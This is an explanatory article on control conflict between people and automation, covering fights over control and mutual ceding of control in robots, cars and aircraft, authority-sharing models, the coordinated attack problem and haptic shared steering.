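# Control conflict between humans and automated agents: fighting over control and mutual ceding of control

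## Shared control, traded control and the two ways they fail

Many machines now have two possible controllers, a person and a program that can do some or all of the same work. Examples are a car with lane-keeping assistance, an airliner with an autopilot, and a rescue robot that can find its own way through a building. Control of these machines can fail in two opposite ways. In a fight for control, the person and the program both try to control the same thing, but with different goals. In a mutual ceding of control, neither controls something that needs controlling, usually because each relies on the other to do it.

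An experiment with a small wheeled robot at the University of Birmingham shows how a fight over control comes about. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes how the robot was sent along a corridor and into offices that stood in for a disaster site, with stuffed animals as victims and hazard signs to identify. The operator sat elsewhere and saw only a video feed and a map. The operator could drive the robot with a joypad (teleoperation mode) or click a point on the map and let the robot drive there by itself (autonomy mode). Both the operator and the software could switch modes at any time. The software compared the robot's speed with the speed that an idealised route planner would recommend, and switched to the other mode when the robot fell far enough behind for long enough.

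*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which a robot's operator and its control-switching software override each other's commands. In one case, operators drove up to a hazard sign to read the letters. The planner's route led to the middle of the room, so the software registered the detour as a drop in performance and switched to autonomy. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. In a simulated disaster site, the same switching software led to about ten such conflicts per run, and a run lasted under five minutes. In tight spaces the conflicts often ended in collisions.

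Software of the same design can also leave a robot with nobody driving. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) gave eight operators of a simulated robot a second task, judging whether two drawn objects were identical or mirror images, and told them to prioritize it. They also added noise to the robot's sensors. When the noise coincided with the second task, autonomous driving got worse and the software switched to teleoperation, handing control to someone busy at another screen. The software is designed on the assumption that whoever receives control is willing and able to use it. Operators can make the same assumption about the software. A participant in one of Chiou and colleagues' simulations said that a completely neglected robot would at least "do something meaningful". If both assumptions are wrong at once,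 nobody drives the robot. Petousakis and colleagues report frustrated, distracted operators but no stranded robot, so their experiment is better evidence that software can hand control to a busy operator than that this leaves robots stranded.

### What the terms mean

The Birmingham robot is a mixed-initiative system, in which the human and the automated agent can each start actions. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, define mixed initiative as a strategy in which humans and robots seize initiative from each other, or relinquish it to each other, as the occasion arises during a mission. "Initiative" here means any element of the mission that someone can control, from wheel motion to the choice of goals. Jiang and Arkin add that "the initiative is mixed only when each member is authorized to intervene" and seize it.

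That condition rules out many systems whose builders used the label. One rescue robot searched for victims while its operator drove, and neither could take over the other's part. In the planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, a user had to trigger every planning operation. Jiang and Arkin call such systems disjoint. Their two verbs, seize and relinquish, also describe the two failures fairly well. Agents fight if they both keep seizing control, and leave the task undone if they both relinquish it.

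A human and an automated agent can share control or trade it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this standard distinction in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. According to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), they said that human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on the same task at different times. One car can do both. A lane-keeping system shares control of the steering when it applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers. This is haptic shared control, because driver and machine sense each other's force through the wheel. Adaptive cruise control trades control of speed with the driver. Emergency braking also trades control of speed, but the machine starts the trade and overrides the driver.

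De Winter and colleagues define shared control narrowly. The task must be one that either partner could do alone under the right conditions. This excludes the computer that keeps an aerodynamically unstable military aircraft flying, because no pilot could do that job by hand. A warning light does not qualify either, because the driver still decides and acts alone.

Whenever two agents can command one machine, a rule or calculation, called the arbitration, has to turn their commands into a single action. In haptic shared control, the forces add up on the wheel itself. In other shared systems, a formula blends the two inputs. In traded control, the arbitration is a switch.

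The level of autonomy is how much the machine decides and does by itself at a given moment. The Birmingham robot has two levels, teleoperation and autonomy, while Sheridan's well-known 1978 scale has ten. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, object that such scales contain no rules for moving between levels, and the Birmingham robot's problems arose during those moves. A single number can also mislead because decision authority may differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*.

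Authority is the right to use a control, to take it from the other agent, or to keep the other agent from taking it. Tessier and Dehais treat authority over a particular resource as a relation between two agents, in which any authority one gains, the other loses. An agent can have authority without exercising control, as when an operator who has the right to drive is not paying attention.

An override is an action by one agent that cancels or replaces the other's. A handover is the transfer of control from one agent to the other, and it is prone to failure in human teams too. Jiang and Arkin cite a man in Florida whose surgeons amputated the wrong leg after staff miscommunicated during a patient handoff. Yet in most of the mixed-initiative robots they surveyed, one agent simply took over, with no procedure for coordinating the transfer.

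Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is doing or controlling. It leads to mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. De Winter and colleagues note that mode errors become more likely when a system has many modes and when it can change mode without the user's command. Mixed-initiative systems are designed to be able to change mode without a command.

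### Four possible states

At any moment, the human, the automation, both or neither may be controlling the machine. These four states are shown here for the remote-controlled robot.

| Who is controlling | What the robot receives | Harmless when | A failure when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Joypad commands | The operator is attentive and can see enough | The operator is struggling and the software stays out |
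| Machine only | Commands from the navigation software | The map and sensors are good | The route or the sensor data are wrong and the operator does not step in |
| Both | Commands from both, together or in quick alternation | The commands serve the same end | The ends differ: a fight for control |
| Neither | No commands | Nothing needs control | The robot needs control: mutual ceding of control |

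The first two rows describe normal control, which can still fail in ordinary ways, such as when people rely too much on automation (misuse) or leave useful automation switched off (disuse).

Shared control requires both agents to act at once, so simultaneous action is not a fault in itself. Tessier and Dehais say that one agent is in conflict with another if the other's goal prevents it from achieving its own. On this definition, a driver and a lane-keeping system that both turn the wheel into the same bend are not in conflict, however hard each one pushes. But their goals must also match over the next few seconds of movement. In Birmingham, the operator and the software shared the mission of searching the building, but they still fought over control because one was heading for the sign and the other for the centre of the room.

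In traded control, only one agent can have control at a time, so a conflict between the two happens over a period of time, not at a single instant. Chiou and colleagues' software could not change the mode again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the struggle for control still continued. They take this as a sign that the struggle happens over several seconds or more.

The consequences of nobody being in control depend on the machine and the moment. A ground robot that stands still while its operator marks a victim's position on a floor plan loses some time. A car at motorway speed keeps moving whether or not anyone is steering. In aviation, Tessier and Dehais mention the case of an autopilot disconnecting without the crew noticing, which leaves neither the crew nor the autopilot flying the aircraft.

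A formal model can easily miss this fourth state. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models control as a variable with only two values, one for the human and one for the autonomous agent, and examines when each should try to take over. If the human stays idle while the agent has control, the agent keeps it. If the agent requests a handover and the human accepts, control always passes to the human. If the human tries to take over without such a request, the attempt succeeds only with some probability. Somebody therefore holds control at every step. That is reasonable for working out takeover strategies, but the variable records only who holds control, not whether they are using it, so a robot in teleoperation mode counts as human-controlled even when its operator is busy with a puzzle.

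The same gap exists in control of decisions as in control of vehicles. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) covers software agents that can either make a decision for their users or pass it to them. According to the paper, either choice can lead to serious failures in teams of agents and people if whoever has control does not make or report the decision in a way that keeps the team coordinated.

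### Why designers let either side take over

Letting only one side change who is in control would be simpler, and Tessier and Dehais describe both ways of doing this. In adaptive autonomy, the machine alone sets its own level of autonomy. It can react faster than a person would, but an operator who sees it going wrong cannot take over at will. In adjustable autonomy, only the human sets the level. The operator can step in at any time, but performance suffers if the operator reacts too slowly or makes the wrong choice. In both designs, one partner sets the level and the other cannot correct its lapses. Mixed initiative is meant to let each partner correct the other's lapses, but it also makes disagreement possible. Tessier and Dehais criticize the designers of one such system for building in a way to detect disagreements without saying whose decision should prevail.

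Both operators and software have lapses. Chiou and colleagues describe the robot operators at the World Trade Center in 2001, who made mistakes while short of sleep and peering through dust, and the power plant workers at Fukushima in 2011, who drove robots for hours in protective suits after only brief training. An operator may also have to talk to the rescue team, or may lose the radio link. The software has trouble in a half-collapsed building that no longer matches its map, and it cannot reliably judge whether a victim is alive. In the Birmingham offices, an unmapped box in a doorway and shiny surfaces that disrupted the laser sensor degraded the software's performance.

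In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2019) studied how well a driver and automation could make up for each other's faults. People drove a simulated vehicle through an obstacle course under three arrangements: the driver took over from the automation by pressing a button, the automation took over when it predicted a collision, or the two used haptic shared control.

The value of the cover seems to depend on how well the software's model fits the task. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, where operators had little reason to leave the planned route, people navigated better and reported less workload when both sides could switch modes than when only the operator could. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the same people had done the task before. The software started an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run. In the real building, where operators strayed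 from the route to look at things, the advantage disappeared, which Chiou and colleagues blame on the fights over control. Twelve volunteers took an average of 328 seconds when only they could switch and 350 seconds when the software could as well, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

### Where the idea came from

The term "mixed initiative" is older than its use in robotics. Jiang and Arkin trace it to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that could hold a dialogue with students. In the 1990s it entered a debate about software interfaces. One camp wanted intelligent agents that would take care of users' needs automatically, and the other wanted graphical interfaces that left users in charge. Marti Hearst, introducing a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, offered mixed initiative as a more productive framing,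 in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Hearst's interest began with a statistics assistant that both made suggestions about a dataset and took direction from its user.

David Kortenkamp and colleagues brought the term into robotics in 1997, when they applied it to planning for traded control. Robots posed problems that a teaching program did not, such as uncertain surroundings, unreliable communication, and operators who could not see what the robot was about to hit.

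The question has since come back to software, because programs can now act on a person's behalf for long stretches. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but cancelling an important meeting may well exceed its authority. If it asks for approval too often, it is of little use, and if it acts too freely, it does things its user never wanted. They observe that users of such systems tend to specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way.

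## How rules about who may take over permit both failures

Precise rules about who may take control do not by themselves prevent either failure. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) sets out a model of such rules that is small enough to go through the combinations one by one. The model deals with "resources", meaning anything an agent needs for its plan, such as a steering wheel, a battery or a piece of information. The difficult ones are those only one agent can use at a time.

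### Access, pre-emption and guarantee

In the model, authority consists of three rights. From weakest to strongest, they are access, the right to use a resource; pre-emption, the right to take it from the other agent whenever necessary; and a control guarantee, which means that the other agent cannot take it back. An agent has a control guarantee exactly when the other agent lacks pre-emption. Because authority is relative to the other agent, a robot might be able to take the wheel from one operator but not from another.

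| Rights | How control changes hands | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has pre-emption, the other no access | It doesn't | The agent with the rights does nothing, and the other is locked out |
| One agent has pre-emption, the other access | The stronger agent takes control at will, and the weaker one waits for a release | The stronger agent keeps control without using it |
| Both have pre-emption | Either takes it at any time | Control passes back and forth without end, or neither agent bothers to take it |
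| Both have access only | Each waits for the other to release it | The agent in control stops acting but never releases it |

The last column mostly follows from the definitions. Mercier and colleagues warn only about cases where both agents have pre-emption, which they call a competition context. Control can then change hands indefinitely, which makes the system inefficient or even dangerous. The Birmingham robot worked under this rule, and Chiou and colleagues attribute its conflicts to the rule.

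Mercier and colleagues use the term "cooperation context" for cases where neither agent may take control from the other, and Tessier and Dehais treat every other combination of permissions as a potential conflict. Calling this arrangement cooperation seems too favorable, because waiting for a release works only if the agent in control lets go when it should. An operator who has fallen asleep or a program that has crashed may not have released control. A rule that prevents fights over control can therefore leave the machine with nobody controlling it and nobody entitled to step in.

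Giving both agents pre-emption removes that obstacle but doesn't guarantee that either will act. All three rights are permissions and don't oblige an agent to do anything, so two agents can both be free to take the wheel and each leave it to the other.

### Changing the rights during a mission

The rights can change. In one of Mercier and colleagues' examples, a robot is driving to a waypoint when its operator unexpectedly starts to steer with a joystick. The robot has access to the steering, but the operator has pre-emption and so takes over the steering. The robot's software then has to look for a new plan that serves both the robot's destination and the operator's, which only the operator knows.

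Next, the operator drives too close to an obstacle. The software first searches for a plan that leaves everyone's rights unchanged. If it finds none, it may change them. In this case, it gives the robot pre-emption and then lowers the operator's right from pre-emption to access, so that the robot can take over the driving and restore a safe distance. Between those two steps, both agents have pre-emption, so even this orderly transfer passes through the combination that allows endless switching. If changing the rights doesn't help either, the software drops one or more goals.

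Somebody must still decide when an agent may gain or lose rights. Mercier and colleagues call this "meta-authority" and leave the criteria for it to future work. People may also object to the decision. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of conflict between people and AI systems, reports that people resist robots in positions of authority, partly because they doubt the robots' legitimacy and fear losing their own autonomy.

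The model is also better at detecting fights over control than gaps in control. It defines two kinds of conflict. In one, two agents are using a resource that only one can use. In the other, an agent is relying on a resource that is no longer available, as when a sensor breaks or the robot loses its safe distance from an obstacle. A working steering wheel that nobody is using fits neither definition, so the software would detect the gap only through its effects, such as the robot drifting too close to a wall.

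### When the rights are clear but the beliefs are wrong

Mercier and colleagues do mention a case with nobody in control. They write that control can change hands unexpectedly because the human takes over, the machine takes over, or "no agent has the authority anymore". Their example of the last is again the autopilot that disconnects without the crew noticing. By their own definitions, though, the crew still has access, since nothing prevents a pilot from taking the controls, but the crew doesn't know that somebody needs to.

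Each agent also needs a correct belief about who is in control. In software, this belief can be as simple as a stored value of "human" or "machine". If the pilot thinks the autopilot is flying while the autopilot's software lists the pilot as flying, neither flies. Under the same rules on authority, both fly if each registers itself as in control. The machine may not enforce the stated rules either, which is why *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, examines which part of an agent enforces each boundary that its user sees.

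Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, analyse two real incidents in which every action was permitted and the outcome still surprised the people involved. One took place in an MD-88 airliner:

1. The pilot entered a target altitude, which armed a function that would level the aircraft off there.
2. Close to that altitude, the autopilot began to level off. In doing so it disarmed the function, which had served its purpose.
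3. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off.
4. The aircraft reached the target altitude and kept climbing, because no remaining mode would stop it.

The autopilot had armed to level off the aircraft, but its own mode change, followed by the pilot's, undid this. The pilot was still relying on the autopilot to level off, and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." This was a mutual ceding of control over one function, while the autopilot was otherwise working.

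The other incident happened in July 2011 to Ressac, a drone operated by the French aerospace laboratory Onera. The drone was flying itself to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took over to land it. The safety pilot could do this at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the drone's software could not detect the switch's position. On the way down, the safety pilot happened to fly over the first waypoint. The software recorded it as reached and moved on to the next leg of the plan, while the ground crew's procedure stayed on the first leg. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot handed control back, the drone set off for the second waypoint. The crew expected it to head for the first, took its behaviour for a malfunction and began to panic. Nobody on site, including about a dozen other team members, worked out what the drone was doing.

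In the drone case, authority was clear and control passed to the safety pilot and back as intended. Pizziol and colleagues call the cause a hidden transition, a change that updates one agent's record of the situation but not the other's. They propose that designers either allow only changes that both agents make together or have each agent inform the other of its changes. Requiring a joint decision would be a poor rule for a safety pilot's switch, which is meant for moments when the automation may be failing. Informing a human may also fail, because the human can miss or misread the message, as most operators did in Mercier and colleagues' robot experiment. Pizziol and colleagues therefore suggest that after sending a message, the software should treat the human's knowledge as uncertain. Two incidents can illustrate how such failures arise, but they are too few to establish how common they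 are.

### Knowing that the other knows

Even two correct beliefs may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who all arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. If one student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without limit, which philosophers and computer scientists call common knowledge.

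The difference matters in a handover. Suppose a car sends its driver the message "you have control", and the driver reads it. Both now have the correct information, but the car's software has no record that the driver read the message. If it stops steering without that record, it risks leaving the car to someone who never saw the message. A driver who confirms can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, and may hesitate in case the car is still steering.

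*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) examines this difficulty through the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes attacking at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that B got the message. B sends a confirmation, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds at most one level to the chain "A knows that B knows that A knows", and so on.

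No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The other general would therefore have to attack even if it hadn't, so the plan would work without that message. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until none are left. But with no messages, B would never have heard of the attack. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) states the general principle: agents can act simultaneously only if they have common knowledge of the conditions that must hold for them to act.

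A handover is more forgiving than an attack, because a short overlap may do no harm. Over an unreliable link, the designer can choose whether to risk having both the car and the driver steer or having neither steer. The car could keep steering until it received the driver's confirmation, which the driver would send only after starting to steer. A lost handover message would then leave the car in control, and a lost confirmation would leave both steering for a while, but at least one of them would always be steering. If the car instead stopped steering as soon as it sent its message, the two would never steer at the same time, but a lost message would leave nobody in control.

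Randomness can also reduce the risk that the parties disagree about whether to act. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a method in which one party rolls a die and sends the result along with its messages. Each party decides whether to act by comparing that number with how far the messages have got through. After R rounds of messages, the chance that the parties disagree is at most 1 in R, so ten rounds still leave a risk of up to 10%. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better in the worst case, in which an adversary picks the messages to destroy without being able to read them. Repeating the message overcomes ordinary random losses much more easily. Between a person and a machine, communication fails more often because the person isn't paying attention than because a message is lost.

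Halpern and Moses also explain that common knowledge arises when everyone is present at the same public event. A switch whose position both pilot and software can sense comes close to this. The drone's switch did not qualify, because only the humans could tell where it was set.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why coordination matters more than how readily each agent acts. Suppose something needs controlling and one agent is enough to do it, but the human and the machine each decide whether to act without any information about the other's choice.

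| Chance that the human acts | Chance that the machine acts | Both act | Neither acts | Exactly one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| A reliable signal tells both who should act | | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the human acts with probability *h* and the machine independently acts with probability *m*, both act (a clash) with probability *hm*, and neither acts (a gap) with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*). Raising *m* while *h* stays the same makes clashes more likely and gaps less likely, and lowering *m* does the reverse. The same is true of changing *h* while *m* stays the same.

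The row with 0.9 and 0.1 represents a default controller, where both sides have settled in advance who normally acts. Compared with two agents who each act half the time, this cuts the rate of each failure from 25% to 9%. Compared with two eager agents, it cuts clashes from 81% to 9% but raises gaps from 1% to 9%, which could be worse overall in a car at motorway speed. A signal that both agents reliably receive and follow removes both failures, because each then acts exactly when the other does not.

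Some experimental support comes from Panagopoulos and colleagues, who left both sides free to switch modes but gave the software more information about the operator. A webcam tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and an algorithm estimated where the operator was trying to go. With 13 people driving a simulated robot, conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 per run and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. The software also started only about half as many switches as before, so part of the gain may have come from making it switch less readily. By the arithmetic above, that change alone should produce more gaps in control. As a safeguard, the new rules switched the robot to autonomy if the operator looked away while it was moving under manual control. But the experiment did not count moments when nobody was in control, so it does not show whether they became more or less common.

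The assumption that the two agents act independently ignores, among other things, that the same events influence both. Suppose that human and machine each act with probability 0.9 in the half of situations that look alarming, and with probability 0.1 in the half that look harmless. Each still acts half the time overall, but clashes and gaps each rise from 25% to 41%.

Assuming independence also leaves out how agents respond to each other, as the Birmingham operators and software did when they kept overriding one another. A person may do less because the machine does more. If the machine's chance of acting rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the human, relying on it, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance that neither acts rises from 1% to 2.5%.

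## Opposing forces on one steering wheel or stick

A steering wheel can take force from a driver and a motor at once, whereas a mode switch gives control to one agent at a time. The driver and the motor can therefore fight for control without switching it back and forth, each pushing against the other while the car follows a path that neither was steering toward.

### Adding forces and blending inputs

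In haptic shared control, the steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels, and the torques (turning forces) from the driver and the motor add up. If the driver pulls left with 3 newton-metres and the motor pulls right with 2, a net 1 newton-metre turns the wheel left, and the driver feels the motor's pull as resistance.

Where there is no such physical link, as with a joystick, the simplest way to blend the operator's input with the software's is a weighted average:

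u = αuₕ + (1 − α)uₐ

Here uₕ is the human's input, uₐ is the automation's, and the weight α ranges from 0 (full automation) to 1 (manual control). Unless the designer adds force feedback, the operator can't feel a disagreement and can notice it only by seeing that the machine doesn't go where the stick is pointing.

The two arrangements also differ when the person lets go. On a steering wheel, the motor still applies its full torque. In a weighted average with α fixed at 0.5, an idle operator still has half the weight, so the machine receives only half of the automation's command. Even the motor's full torque may not be enough to steer well, because designers keep the guidance forces small so that drivers can overpower them. De Winter and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which a car with haptic guidance stayed on the road when drivers let go of the wheel,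 but kept to its lane rather poorly. Driver and guidance together did better in the experiment than either alone.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016) trace conflicts to five possible sources. The driving examples in this table are illustrations.

| Source of conflict | Example |
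|---|---|
| Intent | The driver wants to overtake, and the software plans to stay in the lane |
| Gathering information | The driver sees a motorcyclist whom the sensors miss |
| Processing information | Both register a car at a side road, but only the driver expects it to pull out |
| Decision | Both register an obstacle, but the driver chooses to pass it on the left and the software on the right |
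| Action | Both steer left around the obstacle, but the driver turns earlier and more sharply |

Itoh and colleagues add that conflict is sometimes desirable. The opposing force is a nuisance and worsens performance when the human is right, but it can warn, help or overrule the driver when the machine is right. A driver who is nodding off and drifting towards the verge needs a wheel that pushes back, so low conflict alone does not indicate safety.

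Much everyday conflict arises because the driver and the automation prefer different paths. Oudshoorn, Kolekar and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to cut into a curve while the automation holds the centre of the lane. Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014) write in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control* that many guidance systems compute their torque from one simplified model of lane-keeping, without accounting for differences between drivers.

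Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard (2019) point out in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* that a force on the wheel conveys what the automation is doing now, but not what it will do in a few seconds. A driver who feels a sudden pull to the left may therefore resist a manoeuvre that they would have chosen themselves a moment later.

### A deadlock in numbers

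*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which two controllers, one standing in for a human, jointly move a point-like vehicle across a plane. The controllers have the same forward goal but different sideways goals: 0 for the human and 0.6 for the automation. Each pushes towards its own goal in proportion to the remaining distance, with a gain of 7.3 for the human and 5.2 for the automation, and has a damping term that depends on speed. The weight α is 0.5.

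Once the vehicle stops, the damping terms disappear, and it can only stay still where the two weighted pushes cancel. For a sideways position *y*, that means:

0.5 × 7.3 × (0 − *y*) + 0.5 × 5.2 × (0.6 − *y*) = 0

The solution is *y* = 3.12 / 12.5, or about 0.25. At that point the human pushes towards 0 with 7.3 × 0.25, about 1.8, and the automation pushes towards 0.6 with 5.2 × 0.35, also about 1.8. The vehicle is at rest where neither controller was aiming, and someone watching only the vehicle would see no sign of the conflict.

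Changing the weight moves the stopping point but doesn't end the conflict. The next table uses the same goals and gains as Varga and colleagues and varies only α.

| Human's weight α | Where the vehicle settles | Human's push | Automation's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The agent with less weight has to push harder to have the same effect. As long as both have some weight and neither changes its goal, both keep pushing.

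Varga and colleagues use two measures to detect such a deadlock. Opposition is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. It is 0 when they point the same way, ½ when they are at right angles and 1 when they are directly opposed. Effort mismatch is the difference between the sizes of the two inputs divided by their sum. It is 0 when both sides push equally hard and 1 when only one side pushes. In the deadlock, opposition is 1 and mismatch is 0.

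The software multiplies each measure by 4, adds the results and a term for total effort, and converts the sum *s* into a conflict index between 0 and 1 with the formula *c* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the deadlock, the index is about 0.98.

The automation then yields by moving its goal toward the human's. At each step, 40 times a second, its new goal is a weighted average of its old goal and the human's, with the human's weighted at 0.02 times the conflict index. When the index is near 1, the gap between the goals shrinks by about 2% per step, so it halves in slightly less than a second. In the simulation, the two goals converged and the opposing pushes died away, but the deadlock lasted when the automation did not yield.

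The printed formula for the index most likely contains a misprint, though. It gives the term for total effort as 1/(*E* + 0.01), where *E* is the sum of the squared inputs. If both inputs are zero, the term becomes 100 and the index is almost exactly 1, which would mean maximum conflict when neither side is applying any input. And because the terms the index adds together are never negative, it can't fall below 0.5, yet Varga and colleagues report that it converges to zero once the automation has yielded. A minus sign in front of the effort term would produce the behaviour they report and fit their stated purpose of keeping small, noisy inputs from registering as conflict.

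With either sign, the index is higher when one agent works alone than when two push against each other with equal force, so ordinary manual driving counts as more conflict than the deadlock. For example, if the human pushes at 1.8 and the automation does nothing, the mismatch is 1, the opposition is ½, and the index exceeds 0.99.

The index also can't detect a mutual ceding of control. Two idle agents score 0 with the minus sign and 1 with the plus sign, whether they have ceded control to each other or have reached a common goal and have nothing left to do. Any measure calculated only from the two inputs gives the same result for a parked vehicle and for one that is rolling towards a wall with nobody steering. Telling them apart requires information about the surroundings, such as the time left before a car crosses the edge of its lane.

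### Ways to reduce the conflict

Goal yielding settles every disagreement in the human's favour, even when the human is wrong. It also requires the software to know the human's goal. Varga and colleagues give the software that goal, but software sharing a real steering wheel has to infer it.

*A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* proposes feeding the driver's torque into the path planner, so that when the driver pushes to one side of the lane, the planned path shifts that way too. For remotely operated machines, De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues, in *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, worked on a slower version, which adjusts the supported path from one attempt to the next. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, built a controller to reduce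 steering conflicts because having to fight the torque is one reason drivers reject such systems. According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications*, including a model of the driver helps reduce conflict at the wheel.

Both sides can also give way. In *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider a powered device that helps people with limited mobility get out of bed. The patient has a preferred way of moving and the device has safety limits, so neither should dictate the path. In simulations, which involved no patients, a procedure in which both converge on a common path took less effort from the human than the alternative, in which the path deforms.

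The software can also change the weight instead of the goals. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes software that did this for a robot arm, which people steered by joystick to pick items out of a box. The software kept a probability for each of six possible targets and updated it from the arm's motion and the operator's gaze. The human's weight was the normalised entropy of these probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1. When all six targets were equally likely, the operator had full control of the arm's position. If one target reaches 90% and the other five share the rest equally, the human's weight falls to 0.27.

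Twenty people took an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds under two methods that shift control according to distance from the objects. They also moved the joystick at least 60% less. Yet they rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7, about the same as under the better of the other two methods (5.80). So people can give up a good deal of control without feeling that they have lost it, at least while the software guesses correctly. The experiment did not include planned wrong guesses, which are the worst case for this design because the person's input has little weight when the software is confident, and only that person could correct the mistake.

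### What happens on a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and traded control, using the same automation for both. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. The automation followed a recorded path, which led into a motorcyclist without warning in every automated run.

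In the traded mode, the automation's authority dropped to zero as soon as the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres. It returned gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

To measure conflict, George and colleagues multiplied the two torques and reversed the sign, so that the result is positive only when the torques oppose each other. They ignored torques below 0.2 newton-metres. They expected less conflict in the shared mode but found no difference. But drivers in the shared mode reacted faster to the failure, applied less peak torque and had a longer minimum time to collision.

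Part of the advantage in reaction time may come from the measurement, because George and colleagues detected the driver's response by the onset of conflict when control was shared and by the change of authority when it was traded. They had also told the drivers that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated run. People who have driven for months without a failure may respond quite differently.

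Drivers who experienced more conflict felt less understood by the car. The car was following a recorded path, so this feeling must have depended on how well that path suited the driver. In an exploratory analysis, more conflict in the shared mode was associated with a stronger sense of having sufficient control. Perhaps a driver who overpowers the motor is more aware of being in charge.

Opposing torque doesn't always make steering less accurate. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), which uses a simulated driver, a struggle between a tense driver and the assistance system caused the largest peak deviation from the path, 0.64 metres. A different kind of conflict added to the driver's effort, but it went with the smallest peak deviations in the comparison.

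Drivers can also respond to guidance by yielding to it. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, either attentively or while distracted. With guidance of fixed strength, the distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This reduces conflict torque, but it is also a step towards leaving the steering to the machine. Guidance that adjusted its strength to the driver's forearm muscle activity led to lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane than fixed guidance or manual driving, for both attentive and distracted drivers.

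### Sharing or trading

Even close colleagues disagree about whether cars should share control with the driver or trade it. David Abbink and Joost de Winter argued about it in front of their students for ten years before publishing the debate, with a third author, as *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

Abbink defends haptic shared control, arguing that automation will keep failing unexpectedly on open roads and that drivers should stay involved in the steering as long as they are responsible for catching those failures. Drivers can feel through the wheel what the automation is doing and where it reaches its limits, and they can correct it without switching it off. Abbink's main evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all of those who had handed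 control to the automation left the road.

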